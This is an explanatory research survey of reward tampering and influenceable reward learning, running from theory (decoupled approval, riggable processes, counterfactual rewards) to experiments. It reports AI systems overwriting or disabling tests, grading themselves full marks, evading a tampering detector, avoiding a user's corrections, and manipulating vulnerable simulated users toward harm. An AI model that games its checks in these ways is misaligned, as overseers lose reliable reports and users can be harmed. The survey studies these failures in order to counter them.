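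Suppose tampering again adds 5 to every reading. The learner tampers 90 per cent of the time in one period and 10 per cent in another of equal length, and asks about tampering at the same rates. The average readings are 5.5 for working and 4.5 for tampering in the first period, and 1.5 and 0.5 in the second. But 90 per cent of the queries about tampering come from the first period, and 90 per cent of those about working come from the second. Over both periods, tampering therefore averages 4.1 and working 1.9, although working was ahead by 1 in each period.

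An importance correction solves this by dividing the step size by the probability of the query. Each rare query then has a larger effect, and both periods get equal weight for each action. The averages become 3.5 for working and 2.5 for tampering, which restores the true difference of 1. The policy gradient version doesn't need a separate correction because its update already divides by p(k).

Uesato and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the differences between the estimates converge with probability 1 to the true differences in approval. The proof relies on the learner continuing to visit each state. The estimates themselves may stay too high, but this doesn't affect the choice of the best action.

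One test of the correction used a problem with two states and two actions, where the worse action added 10 to the reading. Each method was run 100 times from random starting estimates. The estimates favoured the better action more than 80 per cent of the time in 98 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none with ordinary Q-learning from approval.

### Tests in REALab

Most simulated environments deliver rewards through a channel the learner can't tamper with. In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a simulated three-dimensional world that stores feedback in physical objects. One block marks a starting point, and its distance from a second block represents the current score. If the learner moves the second block, the reading is wrong until the system next writes a score. If it moves the first block, all later readings are wrong.

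In Uesato and colleagues' main test, the learner collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor that unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

The approval scores came from a neural network trained on the true rewards. The network did not account for tampering, in order to imitate a supervisor who fails to notice it. The table shows the results after training, averaged over 5,000 episodes.

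| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
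| Training on the true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner trained on the true rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is a rough estimate of how often tampering happens by accident. The decoupled policy gradient learner tampered no more often. But most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from replacing rewards with myopic approval. Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18 to 6 per cent for policy gradients and from 26 to 12 per cent for Q-learning. Each result averages only two training runs, though tampering rates typically varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs. The difference in reward between the two policy gradient methods is too small to conclude much from.

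The penalty failed even though its detector seemed reliable. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an ordinary learner that it had not seen before. But the learner trained against it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes by moving both blocks a little at a time.

In a second task, the supervising network had learned to avoid tampering. All the approval-based learners tampered in only 1 to 3 per cent of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68 per cent for ordinary reinforcement learning. Decoupling therefore seems most useful when the supervisor can't recognise tampering. According to the paper, the assumption in its proof does not strictly hold in REALab, so the method can work somewhat beyond the conditions of the theorem.

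Whether a shift in the readings is harmless depends on the type of feedback as well as on decoupling. When the blocks stored the number of the action that a demonstrator would take, learners that imitated that action did much worse than with secure feedback. Adding a constant to every approval score leaves the order of the scores unchanged, but adding one to an action's number turns it into a different action.

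### Myopic approval in language models

In REALab, a myopic learner without decoupling collected apples until a block came within reach, then picked it up or threw it. It had no reason to give up apples to reach a block, because it didn't count the inflated scores it would get later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of protection in language models. Its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each step on its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, not on later rewards.

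The first task had two steps. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned a reward for making the tests correct but not for making them thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass, so its measured reward was high but its programs were poor. With MONA, it had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate high-quality tests. Both methods used the same reward for each step.

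In the second task, the model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary learner still scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others. Changing only the nationality in the application greatly reduced the ordinary learner's score but had no such effect on the MONA learner.

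In MONA, the overseer still judges the step that the model took, so the feedback is not decoupled. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the learner has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the current approval. MONA therefore can't prevent a model from misleading a rater within a single answer, or from writing code that hard-codes the expected test outputs. Decoupling deals with tampering at the current step, so the two methods are complementary.

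The approval also has to be independent of what happens after the step. In a variation on the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment of the summary with the result of passing it to a frozen model, which made the loan decision. The learner could no longer coordinate with its later decisions, but it learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen model responded to that tone. A separate evaluator is not enough if its score depends on an outcome that the learner's action can still affect.

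It is less clear how well the method works when the overseer is a trained model. Heath (2026) studied this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using a small grid world from the MONA paper where the learner can block a camera to score twice. In the published results, ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the camera in 91.5 per cent of episodes. MONA with perfect approval never did, and it completed the task as intended 99.9 per cent of the time.

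Heath's best run with approval from trained classifiers also had no exploitation, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. A learner that has barely learned the task may not have learned to exploit it either, so the absence of exploitation is weak evidence that trained classifiers are safe overseers.

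### What the supervisor has to judge

Approval leaves planning ahead to the supervisor. A reward can just record that the learner collected an apple, while an approval score has to reflect whether walking towards the sensor will help the learner reach a larger apple later. Decoupling makes this harder because the learner often doesn't perform the action being scored, so the supervisor must work out from a description what would have happened and may never find out whether the judgment was right.

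The theorems assume that these judgments are accurate. In the REALab experiments, a network trained on the true rewards scored actions over roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking about larger actions, such as where a robot should go instead of how to move each motor. Such actions are easier to judge, but one may include an entire sequence of tampering, so myopia alone gives less protection.

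Relying on the overseer's foresight also limits what the learner can discover. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and which experts thought was a mistake until it proved brilliant. An overseer who judged each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. Letting the overseer see the outcome before giving feedback would solve that problem but restore the learner's incentive to manipulate the outcome.

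Decoupling does not help once the learner has permanently changed the supervisor's preferences. Kumar and colleagues describe a personal assistant that encourages its user to play addictive games, which makes the user easier to satisfy. Suppose the user initially scores work suggestions 1 and games 0, and each game played permanently raises the score for games by 0.01. After more than 100 games, the user scores games higher in every query, including queries made while the assistant is suggesting work. Drawing the action and the query separately makes no difference, because the user's preferences changed before either draw.

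A myopic learner has no incentive to cause this change, since it gives a suggestion no credit for later scores, but it can still do so by accident. If the assistant keeps suggesting games one time in 20 as exploration, and the user plays each time, the scores will be equal after 2,000 suggestions. If the user plays any more, games will score higher, and training will then favour them. The designers would need to know what the user would have approved without the assistant's influence, which counterfactual reward learning tries to estimate.

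## When can a learner steer which reward function it is taught?

An assistant that encourages its user to play games can change what the user later asks of it. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, traced a motive for such influence to a conflict between learning future values and following current ones. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied a learner that finds out what its reward function is while trying to maximize that reward. They worked out when such a learner can steer the learning process and what follows if it can.

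The learner considered here can influence which answer it receives, even if every answer is sincere and accurately recorded. This differs from the case of the robot in the shower, which has a true reward that its sensor misreports.

### One rule under three sets of beliefs

In their main example, a child asks one of its parents whether to become a banker or a doctor, and permanently adopts the reward function that matches the answer. Reward function B rewards becoming a banker, and D rewards becoming a doctor. Success comes more easily in banking, so the child will get a reward of 10 if it adopts B and 1 if it adopts D.

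In general, a learning process gives the probability P(r | h) of each reward function r after a complete history h, which is the full sequence of the learner's actions and observations. The value of a policy π is

Σₕ P(h | π) Σᵣ P(r | h) r(h).

This formula scores each history with the reward function the learner has adopted by the end of it. A history can therefore score well because the learner did well, or because the learner adopted a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

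Let e(h) = Σᵣ P(r | h) r be the expected reward function after history h, a mixture of the candidates in proportion to their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the average

Σₕ P(h | past, π) e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable.

The process is uninfluenceable if each environment μ that the learner might be in has its own fixed probabilities P(r | μ), and

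P(r | h) = Σ P(r | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over environments. The learner's actions can then help it discover which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function goes with that environment.

The child's rule can meet either definition or neither, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

| The child's belief | Expected reward function after asking the mother | After asking the father | Kind of process |
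|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | ½B + ½D | ½B + ½D | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | ½B + ½D | ½B + ½D | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | B | D | Riggable |

If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact the child can discover by asking either of them. But if the child knows they disagree, it chooses its own career by deciding which parent to ask.

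In the middle case, there is a possible world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child that hears "banker" from its mother may be in that world, and it becomes certain of B, so B would have to have probability 1 there. A child that hears "doctor" from its father may also be in that world, and it becomes certain of D, so D would have to have probability 1 there too. No fixed probabilities can meet both requirements, so the process is influenceable.

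An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. Whatever the learner does, the average of P(μ | h) over possible future histories equals the learner's current probability for μ, because nobody can expect evidence to shift their beliefs in a particular direction. The average reward function is therefore Σ P(μ) e(μ), where e(μ) is the expected reward function in environment μ, which doesn't depend on the policy.

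In unriggable learning, each observation may change the expected reward function, but the average of its possible next values always equals its current value. Such a sequence is called a martingale. If there are finitely many candidate reward functions, the expected reward function also converges as learning continues, with probability 1 under the learner's own beliefs.

### Choosing what every candidate counts as worse

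Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", and that asking the mother now reduces the reward by 1 under either reward function.

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to B | 9 | 10 |
| Reward according to D | 0 | 1 |
| Reward function adopted | B | D |
| Reward according to the function adopted | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 more than asking the mother under both B and D. The child still asks the mother, because asking her earns 9 under B, while asking the father earns 1 under D. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does it.

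They also prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate reward function with another, turns any mixture of them into the same mixture of their replacements, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged.

The construction uses the last point at which two actions, a and b, lead to different expected reward functions. It relabels the rewards so that the function expected after a gives 1 for taking a and 2 for taking b, while the function expected after b gives −1 for taking a and 0 for taking b. All other histories are worth 0. The learner takes a because it earns 1 for a and 0 for b, even though every candidate reward function gives 1 more for b.

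The theorem concerns the learning rule, so a riggable learner may still behave well with its actual rewards. If banking and medicine were both worth 1, the child in the table would ask its father and sacrifice nothing. The relabelled rewards may also look nothing like the originals. But designers can't rely on a riggable process alone for protection, and have to check each set of rewards they use with it.

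### A reversal that counts as unriggable

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether a learner plays white or black at chess, and the learner normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides. The probability that it is given the reward function for a white win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. After a swap, however, the learner is rewarded when its opponent wins, and it chooses to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

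The learning settles as soon as the coin lands, but on the opposite of the intended target. The average in the definition of unriggable does not reflect this because it includes only how often each reward function comes up, not whether the learner gets the white reward function when it is playing white.

Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse to the result that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable. Every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, over a large enough set of environments, with the same predictions and the same expected reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policies.

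For the child whose parents answer independently, the matching process assigns these reward functions:

- 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say banker
- 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say doctor
- ½B + ½D if they would disagree.

After the mother says banker, the father is equally likely to say either career. The expected reward function is therefore the average of the first and third functions, which is still B. But nobody would have proposed the first function, which takes away reward for success as a doctor.

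The converse also applies to the chess example, so there is an uninfluenceable process for which swapping is the best policy. In some of that process's environments, the coin would have landed differently if the learner had swapped, and the reward function depends partly on whether this is the case. Being uninfluenceable therefore protects the intended target only if the reward function depends on the right facts.

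### Pointless questions and avoided questions

Armstrong and colleagues tested the child's problem on a small grid. The learner starts one step from its father, some money and a stethoscope, and two steps from its mother. The money gives a reward of 10 under B, the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under D, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The learner adopts the first answer it hears. If it asks nobody, its reward function remains an even mixture of B and D.

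They compared this ordinary learner with a counterfactual learner, which uses whatever reward function the mother would name if asked. They also treated her answer as correct when calculating the true reward. The table gives the values of the best policies.

| The learner's belief | What the ordinary learner does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual learner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
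| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary learner already knows what its mother will say, but it can adopt B only by hearing her say it. It takes five steps to visit her and then reach the money, although going straight to the money would have taken one step and been better under both B and D.

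In the second case, asking either parent would commit the learner to D, which is worth at most 0.7 after the detour. If it doesn't ask, it keeps the even mixture and expects 4.9, which is half of 10 from the money minus 0.1 for the step. The money is worth nothing under the correct reward function.

In the third case, the father is nearer, so the learner asks him. Its true reward averages 5.2 when the parents agree. When they disagree, it goes to the wrong place and gets −0.3. Each happens half the time, so its true reward averages 2.45 overall.

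Q-learning can converge as usual in these cases because the learner's state includes the reward function it has adopted. In the first two, it converges to a policy that steers what the learner is taught.

The counterfactual learner is designed to follow the parent whose answer is counted as correct, so the comparison doesn't show that it can discover the right target. If the father's answer were correct in the first case, the learner's true reward would be −0.1.

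### What would people have said otherwise?

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy π₀, such as going straight to the mother or doing nothing. In each environment, the learner uses the reward function that the original process would have produced under that default:

P(r | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) P(r | h),

where the sum runs over histories. The policy that the learner actually follows doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so it can't affect the result.

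Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a reward function written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If the learner has to maximise whatever reward function is in the envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If it has to maximise the one people would have written had they never turned it on, it can still write a message, but it learns nothing about what they would have written by doing so.

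Nobody observes what would have happened under the default, so the learner has to estimate it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) argues that it can do so if people form and express their wishes in a stable way that is the same under the default as in what actually happens. That assumption may be reasonable when the default is a week without an assistant, but it is harder to believe when the default is ten years without one. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely unlikely events can lead to strange beliefs, which could be a problem if the default is something the learner almost never does.

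A developer with many users could withhold the system from a random few and see how their preferences develop. That would give a good estimate of the system's average effect, but it wouldn't show what a particular user would have wanted without it.

The method also conflicts with letting people correct the learner later. Suppose an assistant starts booking meetings at midnight and its user adds a rule against this. If the default policy is to do nothing, the user would never have needed the rule, so the counterfactual reward function may not contain it. Everitt and colleagues note that a counterfactual learner may ignore a real update if people would not have made it under the default policy.

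Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable, because the learner's behaviour affects which modifications people make. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to settle much more in advance. Some would rather settle more during learning. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique published online, quotes a proposal in which users report their satisfaction during learning and the reward function adapts in response, to correct any misalignment. If the learner can affect how satisfied users are, it can also affect those corrections.

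Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make a process unriggable by adding a correction to each reward function so that no action changes the expected one. In the example of the child who knows that its parents disagree, if asking the mother is the default, the correction after asking the father is B − D. The father's answer then gives D + (B − D) = B, so the child gains nothing by choosing whom to ask. In other cases, the corrected function can have negative weights, such as 1.5B − 0.5D, and reversals like the one in chess remain possible.

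### Finding incentives in a causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues used causal influence diagrams to study the same problem in a 2019 paper, which they later revised. Arrows in these diagrams run from causes to effects and connect the learner's actions, the state of the world, the reward function and the reward. A learner can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward, so designers can rule out the incentive when no such path exists. The presence of a path doesn't guarantee that the learner has the incentive.

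An ordinary learner can earn more reward by changing its own reward function. In the paper's example, the designers want a learner to collect diamonds, but its program initially rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program, and certain tiles let the learner change the program's settings directly. The best policy for an ordinary learner is to change the settings so that both rocks and diamonds earn rewards, and then collect both.

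One remedy is for the learner to judge every plan by its present reward function. But if a learner rewarded for collecting rocks foresees that a correction from the user would make it collect diamonds instead, it will avoid the user to keep collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues remove this motive by having the learner plan as if its present reward function would also guide all its later actions. In their example, the learner then ends up collecting diamonds as intended. However, a learner that plans this way doesn't prepare for corrections it could have predicted.

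Uninfluenceable learning removes the path in another way. In the version that Everitt and colleagues call direct learning, the intended reward function is fixed but unknown, and what the user says is only evidence about it. The learner then has no incentive to influence this feedback except to make it more informative. That is usually welcome, but they point out that it could include forcefully interrogating the user. The result assumes that the feedback doesn't directly affect the world or the reward, and that it carries information only about the intended reward function.

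A commenter on *uninfluenceable agents*, an earlier LessWrong post, imagined that researchers such as Stuart Russell would find this condition obvious, since the learning processes they propose already satisfy it. But a direct learner never observes the true reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's statements relate to that reward. The designers have to specify this relationship, and if they assume that users always choose more or less rationally, the learner may treat a manipulated answer as a sincere one.

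The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the learner's beliefs. If a child wrongly believes that its parents agree, the learning process is uninfluenceable according to those beliefs, and the child has no motive to steer it. But the child will still ask whichever parent is nearer, and that choice will decide its career.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two remedies. The learner would use an uninfluenceable process but plan as if nobody would ever change it. The learner would then have no incentive to stop people from replacing the process with ordinary updates if it caused problems. This eases the conflict with later correction if people notice the problem.

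### When the system changes what people want

Direct learning assumes that the user has one fixed set of preferences to discover. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person's reward function depends on their cognitive state (their preferences, beliefs and emotions), which the system's actions can change.

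In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob's original reward function gives the first exposure −100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and his new reward function gives each further one +100. Suppose the system maximises the total reward that Bob reports across all steps. Showing him conspiracy theories at every step earns 100 after three steps and more with each step after that, so it is the best policy whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead.

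Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after switching to the second. If the system can achieve a higher long-run average reward after the switch than without it, the best policy causes the switch once the planning horizon is long enough. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent such influence either, since a recommender may choose clickbait that gets an immediate click but later loses the user's trust.

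Including Bob's state of mind in the state of the environment doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which version of Bob should judge each action. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making this choice and find problems with all of them. The table shows five of the eight.

| Who judges the system's actions | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person as they are at each moment | The system gains by making them easier to please |
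| The person as they end up | The system gains by changing them, and their earlier objections don't count |
| The person as they were at the start | The system may lock in their original preferences |
| The person as they would have been without the system | The system can't help them improve their preferences beyond that |
| Every version they could become, none of whom may be worse off than if the system did nothing | Often the system can do nothing at all |

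Locking in preferences can be as harmful as changing them. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function, the best policy under that function keeps him one, even if he would otherwise have recovered. Retraining may not help, because he would express the same preferences each time the designers asked.

The fourth row is close to counterfactual reward learning with inaction as the default. Carroll and colleagues use an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show why it doesn't prevent influence. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he never acts on it, and he would hate being one. Without the system, he would go on wanting to be a poet, so a counterfactual learner would encourage him to become one and to remain one. By his later standards, each step as a poet is worth −10.

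The learner in this example has no incentive to change Derek's preferences, and his dislike of poetry is only a side effect of satisfying his old ones. A comment on *counterfactual control incentives*, a post on the Alignment Forum, similarly points out that a learner scored against a model of the user's original opinions plans in an imagined world that works differently from the real one. A causal diagram of that world can show that the learner has no incentive to influence the user, but the learner's actions still have effects in the real world.

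### Which changes should count?

We can't tell from the mathematics alone which version of a person to trust. Ignoring the Bob whom the system created seems obviously right in the conspiracy example, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers could describe an influence that seems desirable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about people whose moral preferences shift over time. A system should follow some of these changes and ignore others, and designers can't tell which without knowing what caused them.

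*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives criteria for making this judgement about real conversations with chatbots. A user who thinks about the chatbot's view, adopts it and feels that it truly represents their values counts as having learned. A change counts as distortion only if the chatbot's influence in that conversation caused it. Asking whether people endorse their new values is reasonable, but it can't settle the hardest cases, since Bob might also feel that his new beliefs were truly his own.

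Feedback can change without the underlying preferences changing. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a system tries to infer a person's fixed reward function from their behaviour while the person is still learning how to act on it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), the designers deliberately influence how people express their preferences, so that their answers fit the model used in training. An outright ban on influencing feedback would rule out this kind of influence, even though it could make the learned reward function more accurate.

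If users' values really do change, an assistant could update its estimate of those values more quickly. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) suggests that this may partly prevent the assistant from holding users to their old values. But the assistant would also adopt, just as quickly, any new values that it had caused users to hold.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit how far, and how fast, a system may shift someone's preferences compared with a baseline policy. For an educational system, the baseline could be a human tutor, since comparing against no learning at all would set a poor standard. If designers allowed a shift of 1 per cent a month and restarted the comparison each month from the user's current preferences, the permitted shifts could add up to a large change over ten years. Keeping the original baseline would limit the total shift, but designers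 would have to estimate what the user would have wanted after ten years with a different system.

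## Do trained AI systems exploit influence over their own feedback?

Researchers have given language models ways to affect their own rewards and recorded what the models learned to do during training. Reports of these experiments often use the term "reward hacking" for three behaviours that the theorems treat differently. Suppose a developer rewards a model for writing programs that pass a set of tests. The model can exploit the tests without changing them, for instance by writing a program that outputs the expected answers without computing them. It can alter the tests or the record of the results. If people rate the programs, it can also make the raters more generous.

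A model that exploits a flawed but unchanging grader is not influencing its feedback. Like the Perceptron trained on reversed labels, it learns a fixed rule that happens to be wrong. If the model instead alters the grader, it corrupts the reward, as the shower does in the robot example. Changing the raters is the problem called riggable learning.

### Exploiting a fixed grader

The 2026 paper *Verifier Errors in RLVR* contains an unusually clear example from reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. A model has to use a table in the prompt to replace each of six digits with two others, but the grader checks only the last two of the twelve resulting digits. A model that works out the last pair and fills in the rest at random always earns the full reward, although its whole answer is right only about once in 1,024 attempts.

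Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) examined what else models learn from this kind of training. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models trained in exploitable coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. The most reliable remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the tests is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

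Jose and Stastny built an open version of the experiment by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to pass them. Models that learned the exploits used them in nearly every answer by the end of training. As the exploits spread, the models also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where they could frame a colleague for a breach of financial rules. Models that never learned the exploits showed no such change, and models trained on a repaired version of the environment served as a further control. Inoculation prompts kept misconduct close to the level of models that never learned the exploits.

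Inoculation prompts may not work for every model. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute ran a similar study, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and, according to Jose and Stastny, found no measurable benefit.

The open experiment provides little evidence about tampering, because the grader never changed and the prompt supplied the idea of cheating. Other experiments gave models access to the grader.

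### Altering the grader

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their answers. The prompt never suggested overwriting it. An answer earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. After training, Phi-4-mini-instruct successfully overwrote the tests in 99.9 per cent of answers and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in 78.9 per cent. Copies trained without access to the function, and given access only for the final measurement, did so in 2.5 and 1.9 per cent of answers respectively.

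From the first step, the models replaced the tests in many of their answers, but the replacements contained real checks that the models' own programs failed. After about ten steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. After about 25 steps, they went back to replacing the tests, now with code that checked nothing. This pattern appeared in all five repetitions for both models.

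Wu and Tang concluded that the models went back to replacing the tests because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never went back, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. When the researchers limited how many correct answers could contribute to each update, both models went back sooner.

The training method helps explain this. The model writes 16 answers to each problem, and training reinforces an answer according to how many standard deviations its reward is above the average of the 16. If one answer replaces the tests and gets a reward of 3.5 while the others compile but fail, its reward is 3.9 standard deviations above average. If eight of the others solve the problem honestly, the tampering answer's reward is only 0.9 standard deviations above average. Training therefore reinforces tampering less when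 other answers succeed honestly, but it still reinforces it.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked in *Countdown-Code* whether such behaviour comes from reinforcement learning alone or from earlier training. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target. A model could edit both the file that held the problem and the file that held the checker. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat.

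The researchers then trained models on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. o4-mini had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution, and the researchers kept every example that passed the checker, so about 1.2 per cent of the examples, or fewer than 200, showed cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not cheated before, cheated in 96.3 per cent of its answers. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly ever cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20 per cent.

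The preliminary examples may also have taught a particular way to cheat. The Qwen model that had seen them disabled the checker, whereas a smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone usually changed the target to a number it could reach. But the two models also differ in size, so we can't be sure that the examples caused the difference in method.

### Setting one's own grade

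A more direct test of control over the reward is to let a model write it. Africa and Ting (2025) did this in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, with wireheading meaning manipulation of how a reward is measured. They compared three conditions:

- An external score set the reward.
- The model also graded its own answer, but the external score still set the reward.
- The model's own grade was the reward.

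They prove that a learner's best policy in the third condition is always to award itself full marks if honest work earns less. Unlike the self-rewarding models that score an answer by its probability, these models could state any grade.

When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries under the third condition, in which its own grade set the reward, its reward rose to about 0.95 while the external score stayed near 0.05. With external rewards, the reward and the external score were both about 0.20. The model's grade exceeded the external score by about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and by about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on it. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and control over the reward accounts for the remaining 0.37 or so.

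The effect varied with the task. Inflation was only about 0.20 when models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Mistral-7B got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn the task while also learning to raise the reward.

### Influencing what the raters teach

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model being trained writes the outputs that people compare. It can therefore affect the reward model that developers fit to those comparisons, even if it doesn't change anyone's preferences.

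Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, constructed an example of this by training Qwen2.5-7B to answer prompts containing a common phrase in two ways. About half of the answers were good and mentioned "AI", and the rest were poor and did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4 per cent of the time, so it did not favour the word itself.

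In 41 per cent of comparisons, only the better answer contained the word "AI"; in 0.12 per cent, only the worse answer did. A survey of human raters showed a similar imbalance. The resulting reward model favoured the word, and further training raised the share of answers containing it from 19 per cent to 100 per cent.

Part of this rise would have happened without any influence over the feedback. Hahm and colleagues also drew several answers at a time from the model and kept the one that an independent, unbiased reward model scored highest. Answers with "AI" still became more common, because they were better. Their test on other models, where an answer's quality was unrelated to whether it used the word, isolates the effect of the skewed comparisons. Training on the skewed reward raised the share of answers with "AI" from 10.0 to 21.4 per cent in one of these models and from 11.0 to 15.0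 per cent in another. Both increases are much smaller than the headline result.

Retraining the reward model on the biased model's answers eventually reduced the bias. By then, most pairs contained "AI" in both answers, so the comparisons no longer favoured the word. But the fifth round also improved answer quality more slowly. The researchers had deliberately created the link between quality and the word, and they leave open whether such links arise in standard training.

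In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how a model might exploit the people who rate it. They trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, only 2 per cent of the users approved of encouragement to do something harmful. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

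Those users had the same weakness before and after the conversation, so the chatbot exploited its raters without changing them. A different setting came closer to real influence. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to try it. Williams and colleagues, who built the simulated users to respond this way, call the setting unrealistic. The result shows that a chatbot can learn through training to affect its later ratings, but not how often real users would respond like this.

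Adding safety examples to the training data did little to prevent the manipulation. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study by Denison and colleagues from the same year, tested whether models would edit their own reward. According to Williams and colleagues, it found this only in very rare cases, after a carefully designed series of training tasks. Hahm and colleagues add that the edited files did not determine the rewards used in training, so training could not have reinforced the editing. In the newer experiments on test rewriting, tampering does earn reward and can become a model's usual behaviour.

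### How cheating unsettles a measurement

Cheating also makes a finished model harder to assess. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy that the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

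| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
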